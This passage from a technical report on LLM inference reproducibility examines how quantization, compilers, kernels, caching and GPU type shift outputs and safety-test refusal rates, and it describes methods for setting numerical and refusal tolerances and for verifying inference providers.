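| GPTQ, 4-bit | H100 to A100 | Order of floating-point sums | Same |
| GGUF, long prompt | RTX 4090 to V100 | Activations go from 8-bit integers to floating point | Different |
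| FP8 | H100 to A100 | Activations go from FP8 to 16 bits | Different |
| MXFP8 | Blackwell to a GPU that needs the fallback | Activations are no longer rounded | Different |

If both machines use the same scheme, neither result is more correct in principle, and changes in refusals should mostly involve near-ties. If the schemes differ, the machines are in effect running two different quantized models, and one may consistently refuse more than the other. Testing more prompts would then make this difference clearer instead of averaging it out.

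Moving a BF16 original from an H100 to an A100 changes only its rounding errors, but moving its FP8 version also removes the rounding of activations to FP8. The effect of quantization then differs between the two GPUs, so a comparison of FP8 models across GPU generations needs all four runs of the two-by-two design that separates quantization from the stack.

Published results often leave out the information needed to tell these cases apart. Chen notes that engines record the kernel only in their debug logs, and that model cards and benchmark tables omit it. Even a request for a particular kernel may fail silently. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra set one version of their software to use XNNPACK, it ran its standard kernels without reporting an error. They discovered this from the record of each run and discarded the comparison, which would otherwise have looked like perfect agreement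 between two kernels.

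## What a pinned engine version fixes and what it leaves open

An evaluator can avoid some silent kernel changes by pinning the inference engine, which means always running one release or, more strictly, one commit. Pinning fixes the source code, but the model file, the compiled program, the settings and the machine can still vary, so pinning alone does not make a safety score repeatable.

Many published studies don't even name the engine they used. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book, cites a survey of machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine. The survey also found that changing only the engine moved the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points.

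### One commit, two model files

llama.cpp includes a tool that reads a 16-bit model and writes a quantized GGUF file. Two people who compile this tool from the same commit might expect to get the same file from the same model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a preprint, tested this with release b10448. They compiled it with the gcc compiler on an x86-64 Linux machine and with the clang compiler on an Apple M4, which has an ARM processor. They then quantized one 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on both machines.

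Each compiled tool wrote the same bytes in all ten repeats. The files differed between the machines for Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS (another 4-bit type) and matched only for Q8_0. After Liu and Tsai recompiled both tools with the flag `-ffp-contract=off`, the files matched for all four types.

The flag turns off fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that computes a × b + c. Separate instructions round the product and then the sum, while the fused instruction rounds only the sum, so the results can differ. With three significant digits, for example, separate instructions round 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0088, which is more accurate.

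Compilers can replace a separate multiply and add with a fused multiply-add without the programmer asking for it. Clang does this by default on ARM. A standard x86-64 build does not, because the baseline x86-64 instruction set has no fused multiply-add. The two default builds therefore did different arithmetic with the same source code.

The difference reaches the file through the choice of scales. Types such as Q4_K_M store each weight x as a small integer code q, and each block of weights shares a scale s, so the restored weight is about s × q. To choose s, the tool searches for the value with the smallest error

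Σ hᵢ (xᵢ − s·qᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the importance of each weight. If two candidate scales are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the new scale can then change the codes. Q8_0 involves no such search, which explains why it matched.

### How much the compiler changes

In the Q4_K_M file, 0.22 percent of the weights differed between the fused and unfused builds. Among those weights, the median change was 1.4 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor (one of the arrays that make up the model). A single 4-bit step is typically about 27 percent of that standard deviation. If rounding errors are spread evenly, quantization moves the average weight by a quarter of a step, or about 7 percent of the standard deviation. The median change caused by the compiler is thus about a fifth of the average rounding error.

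Liu and Tsai measured the effect on output only by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 10.744 for the file from the fused build and 10.750 for the other, a difference indistinguishable from zero given its standard error of 0.005. They did not test refusals or other safety behaviour. A noticeable shift in the overall refusal rate seems unlikely from these figures, although a few borderline prompts could still change from refused to answered, or the reverse.

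Small changes to weights can affect a model's output. In another experiment, Liu and Tsai edited the numbers that represent one word in the model's vocabulary, changing each by at most 10 percent of the standard deviation. This changed the greedy next token on two of three prompts; for "the opposite of hot is", the model continued with "hot". But Liu and Tsai chose those edits to change the output, whereas a compiler's rounding is not designed to do so.

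The share of differing bytes grew with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the two larger models, Liu and Tsai compared fused and unfused builds on the Apple machine rather than two machines. At 1.5 billion parameters, this shortcut gave exactly the same differences as the full comparison. They measured perplexity only on the smallest model, so it is unknown whether the effect on output also grows.

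### The importance matrix and the recipe

Many GGUF files also depend on an importance matrix, or imatrix, which supplies the hᵢ in the formula. A publisher makes one by running the model over a sample text and collecting statistics for each weight, and this run has its own rounding errors.

Liu and Tsai recomputed the imatrix for a published version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same text and the llama.cpp release named in its model card. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the median difference was only about 0.006 percent. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. Turning off fused multiply-add left the ARM machine's imatrix unchanged. A laboratory therefore needs the publisher's own imatrix to recreate a file.

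The name of the quantization type may not be enough to reproduce a file either. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild one publisher's Q4_K_M files for four Qwen models, using the release, imatrix and type given on each model card, but reproduced none of them. For three of the models, the publisher had stored some tensors at a higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M recipe. When Liu and Tsai copied the type of every tensor from the published files and used unfused arithmetic, all three matched.

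The fourth file came from an older release, b3772, and matched none of six builds. That release compiles its quantization code with `-march=native`, which lets the compiler use every instruction available on the machine where it runs. The developer bmwiedemann (2025) explained in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* that compiling llama.cpp on different machines therefore gave different programs. The developer's change, which llama.cpp adopted in January 2025, turns the option off by default if the person compiling sets a standard variable for reproducible builds. The newer releases that Liu and Tsai tested compile their quantization code without the option.

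The compiler's version can also matter. Apple's clang began to fuse operations by default in version 14, according to *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, a code change from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP. The developers noticed the problem when they reorganized an audio program and its output stopped matching the old version's bit for bit. They fixed it with the same flag that Liu and Tsai used.

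Pull request 25353 to llama.cpp would add that flag to the quantization code. It was opened in July 2026 and was still open in September, according to Liu and Tsai. Until developers merge it, default builds of the same commit can write different files. Even the flag does not guarantee identical bytes. In release b9222, some Q8_0 files from the ARM machine still had different codes in blocks where every weight was zero, although the restored weights were the same.

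### Publishing a hash of the finished file

An evaluator can avoid all of this by using the finished file instead of rebuilding it. A hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes. With a secure method such as SHA-256, two different files will in practice never have the same hash. If a safety study publishes the hash of the GGUF file it tested, anyone who downloads the file can confirm that the weights are the same. The hash also covers the chat template stored in the file, though an engine may be set to use a different template.

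A laboratory that quantizes its own copy has to publish the file as well as the hash, since others may be unable to recreate the file. Of the 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined, only 19 recorded the llama.cpp release, and none recorded the compiler, processor type or fused-arithmetic setting. Even a rebuilt file with identical weights can have a different hash, because the quantization tool writes the imatrix's local path into the file.

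A file can match its published hash without being a faithful copy of the original model, because someone could alter the weights and then publish a hash of the result. A rebuild would reveal this if honest builds always gave the same bytes, but builds differ between compilers, so small alterations can go unnoticed. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model could each move by one step without exceeding the variation among honest builds.

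These results apply to llama.cpp, which quantizes on the CPU. Liu and Tsai did not test whether files made with GPTQ and AWQ tools, which usually run on a GPU, can be rebuilt.

### Attention kernels and cached prompts

Replies can still change when both the model file and the engine version are fixed. vLLM can use any of several kernel libraries to compute attention. Verma ran 256 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K through Qwen3-8B in vLLM 0.11.0 with greedy decoding, once with FlashAttention and once with FlashInfer, keeping everything else the same.

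The text differed on 52.0 percent of problems with a reply limit of 256 tokens, and on 55.1 percent with a limit of 512. Repeated runs with the same library differed on only 0.86 percent, so variation between runs cannot explain the result. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with differences on 39.1 and 43.0 percent of problems, respectively.

Accuracy changed much less. With the longer limit, Qwen3-8B answered 90.2 percent of the problems correctly with FlashAttention and 92.6 percent with FlashInfer, a difference of six problems. One comparison of this size does not show that either library is better.

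Prefix caching has a similar effect. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, the engine can store its calculations for that text and reuse them. In one of Verma's tests, 40 requests shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens, and caching made them 5.4 to 8.3 times as fast. Many operators will want that speedup. In another test, caching changed 30 to 52 percent of replies, depending on the model.

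Verma then checked how often caching changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, over 1,000 problems per model:

| Model | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 |

Between 2 and 5 percent of the answers flipped, but overall accuracy barely changed. The accuracy changes were small compared with the variation among the five sets of 200 problems that Verma used.

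None of these tests measured refusals. In the comparison of attention libraries on Qwen3-8B, the replies first differed at a median of around character 224, roughly forty words in. Like most differences between outputs from different GPUs, that probably comes after a chat model has begun to refuse or comply, so refusals should change much less often than the text does, except perhaps on borderline requests.

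Caching could also make the results of a safety test depend on the order of its prompts. If all the prompts share a long system prompt, the engine processes that text in full for the first request and reuses the stored calculations for later ones. Restarting the server or shuffling the prompts would change which request comes first. Verma did not test the effect of order.

### What a commit leaves open

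The attention library and the cache are only two of the things that can vary between two runs of the same commit:

- Compiler and flags. These determine which instructions the engine uses and whether it fuses operations. In llama.cpp, they can also force a different kind of matrix multiplication on the GPU.
- Mathematical libraries. NVIDIA's cuBLAS picks a kernel for each GPU and matrix shape, and another release of the library may pick a different one.
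- GPU driver. The driver belongs to the host machine, not to the engine's source code. The size of its effect on replies, with everything else fixed, appears to be unmeasured.
- GPU type and number. Both can change greedy output, as Yuan and colleagues found, and Cooper and colleagues showed that a change of GPU type is enough by itself.
- Batch. Verma sent one prompt to gpt-oss-20b in five batch settings and got three or four different replies. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only some of its weights. A tiny numerical change may send a token through different ones, though Verma did not record whether this happened. Differences in batching can also make greedy output appear to depend on the random seed.
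- Number of CPU threads. In Liu and Tsai's tests, using six or eight threads made no difference to the quantized file. They did not test text generation.
- Chat template. The engine may take it from the model file, from separate settings or from the user, and some templates insert the current date.
- Length limit. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 51.6 percent of GSM8K in Verma's tests, compared with 93.2 percent at 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off most of its answers.

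Measurements of variability can themselves be hard to repeat. In a first test across the five batch settings, Verma got two different replies from Qwen3-8B and four from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In five repeats of the test, the counts were one and two. So an evaluator who reruns a safety test once and sees no flips has learned little about how often flips occur.

A container fixes more than a commit does because it packages the compiled engine with its libraries. Two laboratories can then run the same program without compiling it themselves, as long as they identify the container by its hash and not by a tag such as "latest". The container still uses the host's GPU and driver, and the engine may choose its kernels only when it starts.

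### ReproFuse: the same arithmetic on three GPUs

To get identical results from different GPUs, an engine has to perform the same operations in the same order on each. ReproFuse, the set of kernels Cooper and colleagues wrote, does this for a model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. It reads 16-bit weights, converts them to FP32 inside the kernel and follows four rules.

The first concerns the multiplications. GPUs normally use tensor cores for speed, but NVIDIA doesn't document exactly how these units add products, and the method varies between generations. ReproFuse instead uses only fused multiply-add on the GPU's general-purpose cores. The IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies the result of this operation to the last bit. Liu and Tsai's files differed because one build used fused multiply-add and the other did not. In ReproFuse, every GPU uses it at the same steps,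 so it causes no disagreement.

Cooper and colleagues tested each rule by removing it. When they allowed tensor cores with TF32, a shortened version of FP32, the A100 and L40S agreed on all nine test multiplications, but the H100 disagreed with both on every one. They had switched TF32 off in PyTorch, the library beneath the engine, but kernels written in Triton still used it unless the code for each multiplication disabled it. An accurate record of settings can therefore fail to show what arithmetic the kernels used.

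ReproFuse also does not use autotuning, in which software tries several kernel configurations and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs, and the selected configuration was the same across them for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single A100 changed the result for one of the nine shapes, because two configurations were almost equally fast. An engine that autotunes at startup can therefore select a different kernel after a restart, even in the same container on the same hardware.

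Another rule fixes how the kernel divides a long sum. A rule designed for speed would split one of the test multiplications into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because the GPUs have different numbers of cores. ReproFuse chooses the number of parts based only on the length of the sum, and always adds the subtotals in the same order. When Cooper and colleagues let the GPU add the subtotals in whatever order they finished, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 tests. Thinking Machines Lab says ordinary inference kernels typically avoid this random variation.

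The last rule makes a request's result independent of the batch, as long as the engine processes at most 64 tokens in one step. Above 64 tokens, ReproFuse switches to a configuration meant for long prompts, and the result can change.

The results support the method. In seven test multiplications, the A100, L40S and H100 gave identical bits. In full runs of three models on four sets of questions, every response matched on all three GPUs except Qwen3-4B's response to one GSM8K problem, which still had the same final answer. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to an attention kernel on the H100.

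Attention, normalization and the final choice of token still use vLLM's own code, which may differ between GPUs. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical at 98.4 percent of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6 percent between either of them and the H100. The H100 therefore still produces the same text as the other two only when the remaining differences are too small to change a token.

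### Speed and quantized models

ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, the earlier method that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in FP32. The largest gains were on the L40S, while on the A100 and H100 it was at most 1.43 times as fast. Cooper and colleagues don't give an overall figure for the slowdown relative to ordinary BF16, but Zhu and colleagues measured LayerCast as 12 to 13 times slower than BF16 on the A100 and H100. Dividing that by ReproFuse's gains on the same GPUs gives a slowdown of about 8 to 11 times. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and settings, but the slowdown is clearly too large for most public services.

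Cooper and colleagues tested ReproFuse with BF16 and FP32 weights but not with quantized models, and ReproFuse does not read GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF weights directly. For a format that rounds only the weights, an evaluator could expand them to 16 or 32 bits and load the result as an ordinary model. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would keep the effect of the rounding and make the linear layers agree between GPUs, but lose the memory savings of quantization.

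The same approach would not work for W8A8 models because their engines also round the activations. Expanding the weights would leave out that step, so the test would apply to a different numerical scheme from the one users run. To cover W8A8, someone would have to write kernels that fix how activations are rounded, the order in which the scales apply, and the other floating-point steps.

### What each level of pinning guarantees

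The levels below combine these findings with the tests of batch-invariant modes.

| What the evaluator pins | What this fixes | What can still change a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model file, by hash | The weights and any template in the file | The whole stack |
| Engine version | The released source code | Compiler, libraries, settings, hardware, batch |
| Engine commit | The exact source code, including unreleased changes | The same as for a version |
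| Container, by hash | The compiled engine and its libraries | Driver, GPU type and number, settings, batch, cache |
| Container, hardware, driver and settings | Almost everything except the work the server is doing | Batch, cache contents, kernels tuned at startup |
| The same, with batch-invariant mode | Replies at any batch size, for supported models on that GPU type | A change of GPU type; possibly the cache |
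| Cross-GPU kernels such as ReproFuse | Linear layers on the three GPU types tested | Attention and other steps; large batches |

Every row of the table after the first assumes the same model file. Each level also assumes the same prompts, template and decoding settings.

A result that repeats perfectly on one stack may still not be representative of other stacks. Suppose a safety test has 500 prompts, and on 20 of them refusal and compliance are so nearly tied that the outcome on each stack is effectively a coin toss. The number of refusals among those 20 then varies across stacks with a standard deviation of √(20 × ½ × ½), or about 2.2 prompts, which is 0.45 percentage points of the whole test. If the original and quantized models each have 20 such prompts, and the coin tosses are independent, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard deviation of about 0.63 percentage points.

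Pinning the stack makes chance outcomes repeatable but does not remove their effect on the score. If the quantized version happens to refuse five fewer prompts on that stack, it will score one point lower every time, even if quantization makes no difference on average. Repeating the identical run a hundred times therefore provides no more evidence than running it once. R1-Qwen's AIME scores on A100s show the same problem on a larger scale, since a laboratory that pinned any one of the six configurations could have reproduced its score without learning what the other five would produce.

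Some differences do not average out across prompts. An FP8 model rounds its activations on an H100 but not on an A100, and a different chat template can change replies throughout a test. In those cases, a result from a pinned engine version may be right only for people who use the same stack. GGUF users run their models on many kinds of laptops, desktops and servers, so no single stack represents them all.

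Pinning is still the right starting point for a comparison. If the original and quantized models run in the same container on the same machine, an engine update cannot cause the difference between them. The evaluator can then change one part of the stack at a time, such as the attention library or the GPU, and count the flips. Verma's repeated runs with the same library show why the evaluator also needs to rerun the unchanged stack to learn how many flips would have happened anyway.

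## How numerical tolerances between machines are set

Laboratories that cannot run the same hardware and software have to decide how large a numerical difference to accept. Engineers set tolerances for single kernels, a model's probabilities and whole benchmarks. Two machines can be within tolerance at one level and outside it at the next.

### Kernels

A kernel test runs one operation in two ways and compares the outputs. The usual check accepts a result x against a reference value y if

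|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows for rounding errors, which grow with the size of the number. The absolute tolerance, atol, covers values near zero, where a purely relative test would reject tiny differences.

The table compares the default tolerances in ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for running trained models, with those in PyTorch's function for testing whether two results are close. The second column gives the largest relative error from rounding a number once.

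| Format | One rounding | PyTorch, rtol | PyTorch, atol | ONNX Runtime, rtol | ONNX Runtime, atol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| FP16 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| BF16 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

PyTorch's relative tolerance is 22 times the error of a single rounding in FP32, but only twice the corresponding error in FP16 and four times that in BF16. These multiples follow no obvious rule, so the developers probably relied on experience. ONNX Runtime's developers added an absolute tolerance because tests with only a relative tolerance failed too often, according to *Update tolerance of provider tests to fix flaky tests*.

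The same result can pass one library's tolerance check and fail the other's. If the BF16 reference is 0.001 and the result is 0.002, PyTorch allows a difference of 0.000026 and rejects the result, while ONNX Runtime allows 0.02 and accepts it. For a reference of 10, PyTorch is more lenient, allowing a difference of 0.16 while ONNX Runtime allows 0.12.

Two kernels can pass either test and still produce different text. Given the same integers, Chen's two INT8 kernels differed by at most one BF16 step, which is no more than 0.8 percent of the value, or half of PyTorch's tolerance. Yet the texts generated with the two kernels never matched.

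The default is much stricter for quantized numbers, which PyTorch converts back to floating point and compares using the FP32 tolerances. Suppose the scale is 0.05, and two machines round 2.4999 and 2.5001 to the integers 2 and 3. The restored values are 0.10 and 0.15, but the test allows a difference of only about 0.00001, so at this scale it accepts only identical integers.

llama.cpp's developers use a measure that covers the whole output at once, the normalized mean squared error. If a is the reference and b the result, then

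NMSE = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

Their limit for matrix multiplication is a normalized mean squared error (NMSE) of 0.0005. Its square root is 0.022, so the limit allows a typical error of about 2.2 percent of the typical output. Correct code can come close to this limit. One multiplication test, with 5-bit weights and only 16 outputs, failed a few times in a thousand runs, once with an NMSE of 0.000509.

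Ferrum, another inference engine, has tests modelled on llama.cpp's. Its documentation explains that NMSE does not depend on the scale of the outputs, whereas the largest absolute difference does. But because NMSE is an average, it can miss a single bad value. If a kernel returned zero for one of 4,096 outputs of similar size, the NMSE would be 0.00024 and the kernel would pass, although a check on each output would catch the mistake.

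llama.cpp also has limits for quantization itself. In *test quantize fns*, a file of tests for its quantization routines, the largest permitted error in a dot product is 0.03 for 4-bit floating point, 0.04 for low-bit types and 0.15 for ternary types, which allow three values per weight. The test data come from a cosine wave, not from a model. Such a test can show that a routine is broken, but not how much a real model loses.

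### Logits and probabilities

The llama.cpp script *check nmse* applies the same measure to a model's logits to check the model after conversion to another file format. NMSE is a poor guide to greedy decoding because it averages over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has 100,000 logits with a variance of 4, and the top two differ by 0.1. If those two swap values, the greedy choice changes, but the total squared error is only 0.02 and the NMSE is 0.00000005.

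Two other measures give more weight to the likely tokens. The log-probability error is |log pᵢ − log qᵢ|, where p and q are the probabilities that two machines give to the same token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the signed difference over the vocabulary, weighted by p:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If no logit changes by more than ε, the log-probability error is at most 2ε and the KL divergence is at most ε²/2. For ε = 0.05, these limits are 0.1 and 0.00125. Greedy decoding can still pick a different token when the KL divergence is small. For example, if the probabilities of "I" and "Sure" change from 50.5 and 49.5 percent to 49.5 and 50.5 percent, the KL divergence is only 0.0002, but the reply now begins with "Sure" instead of "I".

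To set a tolerance on probabilities, an evaluator needs to know how much they vary when nothing has changed. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, a January preprint, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this for four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran the models in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910.

Fu and colleagues used ten exam questions as test prompts, batched each with 1 to 15 others, and ran each setting 50 times. At every position they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. They stopped at the first position where any run chose a different token, so that all the probabilities they compared followed the same text.

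About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent across the 50 runs, and only about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. These figures are less reassuring than they seem because roughly 90 percent of recorded tokens had a probability below 0.1 and were rarely serious candidates. Tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more than those near 0 or 1.

The logits themselves varied by similar amounts at every level of probability, so the softmax function must produce the pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small shift Δ in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of the first by about

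p(1 − p) · Δ

Cooper and colleagues found a median shift of 0.063 between GPUs. A shift of that size moves a probability of 50 percent by about 1.6 percentage points, but one of 99 percent by only 0.06. A fixed tolerance on probabilities is therefore hardest to meet at near-ties, while a fixed tolerance on log-probabilities is hardest to meet for unlikely tokens, whose log-probabilities change by almost the full shift.

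Run-to-run variation increased with batch size, but it was similar in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and almost the same on all four devices. This does not show how far the devices differed from one another, because two GPUs could each vary very little between runs and still disagree consistently.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run could show how sensitive a model is, based on how often the most likely tokens have similar probabilities. In a safety test, an evaluator could look for prompts where neither a refusal nor a compliant opening is nearly certain. Nobody appears to have tested this on harmful requests.

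### Whole benchmarks

Benchmarks apply the tolerance to the final score. MLPerf Inference, an industry speed benchmark, has usually required systems to reach 99 percent of the reference model's accuracy, with a stricter target of 99.9 percent for some models. If the reference scores 80, the targets are 79.2 and 79.92. Companies can use lower precision to gain speed as long as the score meets the target.

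Such a target limits the net loss but not the number of flips, which Dutta and colleagues found can be large even when accuracy hardly changes. A 99 percent target for refusals would have the same problem. If the original model refused 90 percent of requests, a version that refused 89.1 percent would pass, no matter how many flips had cancelled out.

### Checking an inference provider

The most careful work on tolerances comes from a commercial problem. A customer who pays a provider to run an open-weight model wants to know that the provider is not using a cheaper, quantized version. The customer can recompute the reply, but the numbers will not match exactly on different hardware, so the check needs a limit on the difference that only dishonest providers exceed.

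In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The customer passes the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. Large activations are the most reliable because rounding disturbs them least. In one test, the exponents matched for 99.5 percent of the top 128 values, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

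For BF16, the check fails if any of three measures exceeds its limit. Mantissa differences count only where the exponents match.

| Measure | Highest in honest runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents that differ, out of 128 | 28 | 38 |
| Mean difference in mantissa | 6.3 | 10 |
| Median difference in mantissa | 4 | 8 |

The honest runs, which included A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and three attention kernels, produced at most 28 differing exponents. At least 67 exponents differed when the provider added an undisclosed instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it used another model. The limit of 38 lies between the honest maximum and these figures.

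Ong and colleagues report no false alarms, but they chose the limits after examining the errors in the same runs, so the result is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if 1,200 new replies produced no false alarms, that would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.25 percent.

The limits are less effective at detecting quantization. In preliminary tests, the margin between FP8 and BF16 was small, and Ong and colleagues expect to separate them reliably only when the generator and checker use the same hardware and attention kernel. A tolerance wide enough to accept a BF16 model on any GPU can therefore also accept an 8-bit model. The checker's precision also matters, since a BF16 checker accepted replies generated in FP32, but an FP32 checker rejected every reply generated in BF16.

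*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project in which untrusted computers generate text for the model to learn from. Validators check the work with TOPLOC, then reward valid batches and penalize invalid ones. A false alarm costs an honest contributor money, which is a reason to keep the tolerances loose.

### When an honest run looks more quantized than a quantized one

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a preprint, use the tokens of the reply instead of its activations. The checker feeds the reply through a trusted copy of the model and finds the token it would have chosen at each position. The score for that position is

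s = z(checker's token) − z(provider's token)

where z is the checker's logit, so matching tokens score zero. If the model samples at random, both sides use the same seed, and z includes the same random number for each token. The checker then caps extreme scores and takes the average over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues calibrated the limit using honest runs of the unquantized model with different GPUs and GPU counts, and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent. The table shows how other runs compared with a BF16 reference in vLLM on one H200. Each cell gives the share of matching tokens, followed by the mean score.

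| Run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, vLLM, A100 | 99%, 0.00 | 99%, 0.00 | 97%, 0.02 |
| BF16, Hugging Face, H200 | 99%, 0.00 | 99%, 0.00 | 95%, 0.06 |
| FP8 model, vLLM, H200 | 97%, 0.01 | 97%, 0.01 | 97%, 0.01 |
| 4-bit model, vLLM, H200 | 92%, 0.04 | 92%, 0.05 | 93%, 0.05 |

Quantization is clearly distinguishable from a change of GPU or engine in the two smaller models, but not in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model. The unquantized model scored 0.06 in Hugging Face's library, higher than the 4-bit version in vLLM. Moving the unquantized model to an A100 also had a larger effect than converting it to FP8 on the H200. By this measure, an evaluator who changed engines could mistake an unquantized model for a 4-bit one.

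Karvonen and colleagues excluded this model's Hugging Face runs from their main pool of honest runs because they considered the difference too large to treat as noise. They add that users have to decide which differences to accept. The 1 percent false-alarm rate therefore applies only to that pool, and an honest provider using Hugging Face's library would presumably trigger alarms more often.

With that pool, the method detected the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from a few hundred tokens. The figures below give the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest run. The cache in the second row stores the engine's data about earlier tokens.

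| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cache in FP8 | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.998 |

A second version of the method compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to recognize the 4-bit model, with an AUC above 0.999. It needs less text because activations differ even where the tokens match. These results show only that the 4-bit model's numbers differ by more than those of the honest runs did, not whether the model refuses less often.

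For everyday use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance more simply, by running the reference model with its cache in FP8 and accepting any difference no larger than the one this causes. This may suit a customer checking a provider, but it would be circular in a study of quantization, because the tolerance would treat the effect of one kind of quantization as noise.

The method can also detect differences that are not numerical. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq scored close to the BF16 reference and SiliconFlow close to the FP8 reference, consistent with their advertised formats. The other three scored higher, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

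A tolerance fitted to ordinary models does not bound the behaviour of models that someone has altered on purpose.

### Why a logit tolerance does not bound a refusal rate

If two machines run the same model and no logit differs between them by more than ε, the gap between the top two tokens can change by at most 2ε. The top token can therefore differ only where that gap is 2ε or less, and the number of differences depends on how many gaps are that small.

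PyTorch's BF16 tolerance, applied to logits, would allow large changes in token probabilities. It accepts a difference of about 0.32 in a logit of 20. If "I" has a logit of 20, "Sure" has a logit of 19.4, and all other tokens have negligible probability, then "I" has a probability of 65 percent and "Sure" has 35 percent. If the logit for "I" fell by 0.31 and the logit for "Sure" rose by 0.31, both changes would pass the test, and "Sure" would become the more likely token.

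Even rare changes add up over a long reply. Suppose 0.05 percent of steps have a gap small enough to flip, and all of them do. The share of 200-token replies that diverge somewhere is then

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

Most of these replies would keep their label, but how many would change can't be determined from ε alone. In a test of 500 prompts that the model refuses or answers with near certainty, the refusal rate may not change. In another 500-prompt test with the same logit tolerance, 50 prompts might have a first-token gap below 2ε. If the model refuses all 50 on one machine, the refusal rate could be up to 10 points lower on the other.

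An evaluator could turn ε into a guarantee by checking the gap at every step of every reply. A reply whose gaps all exceed 2ε must be identical on both machines, so only the labels of the remaining replies can change. If ε is 0.05, the gaps must exceed 0.1. In the data from Cooper and colleagues, about 1 percent of positions have a gap below 0.1, so about 87 percent of 200-token replies would contain at least one. The evaluator could then guarantee only that no more than 87 percent of labels change, which is useless.

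After the first changed token, moreover, the logits can differ by far more than ε, even if every kernel meets its tolerance.

### Setting a tolerance for refusals

Since no numerical tolerance translates into a refusal rate, an evaluator has to measure the variation in refusals directly. The approach that Karvonen and colleagues use for tokens can be adapted to a safety test:

1. Decide which GPUs, engines and batch sizes the result should cover.
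2. Run the unquantized model on one reference stack and on n other stacks drawn at random from that range. Keep the prompts, chat template, length limit and refusal scorer the same.
3. For each of the n runs, record the change in the refusal rate from the reference and the number of flips.
4. Use the largest change in the rate, in either direction, as the tolerance for the rate, and the largest number of flips as the tolerance for flips.
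5. Check both limits on further stacks that played no part in setting them.

Limits are more trustworthy when they are set from more runs. If another honest run comes from the same range of stacks as the first n, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 runs, so the chance that it exceeds a given limit is at most 1/(n + 1). With three runs, the false-alarm rate for each limit could be as high as 25 percent. Keeping it to 5 percent takes 19 runs, and keeping it to 1 percent takes 99.

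The runs have to differ in the ways that users' machines differ, since repeating one fully pinned run would give a tolerance of zero. The evaluator must also decide whether to include a difference such as a new chat template, as Karvonen and colleagues had to decide for the Hugging Face runs. Including such a difference widens the tolerance and may hide a real effect of quantization.

In the earlier test of 500 prompts, the model is equally likely to refuse or comply on 20 of them on each stack. Two runs of the unchanged model would differ on 10 prompts on average, and on 14 or fewer about 98 percent of the time. Their refusal rates would differ by no more than about 1.2 percentage points in 95 percent of comparisons. Suitable limits would therefore be about 14 flips and 1.2 points.

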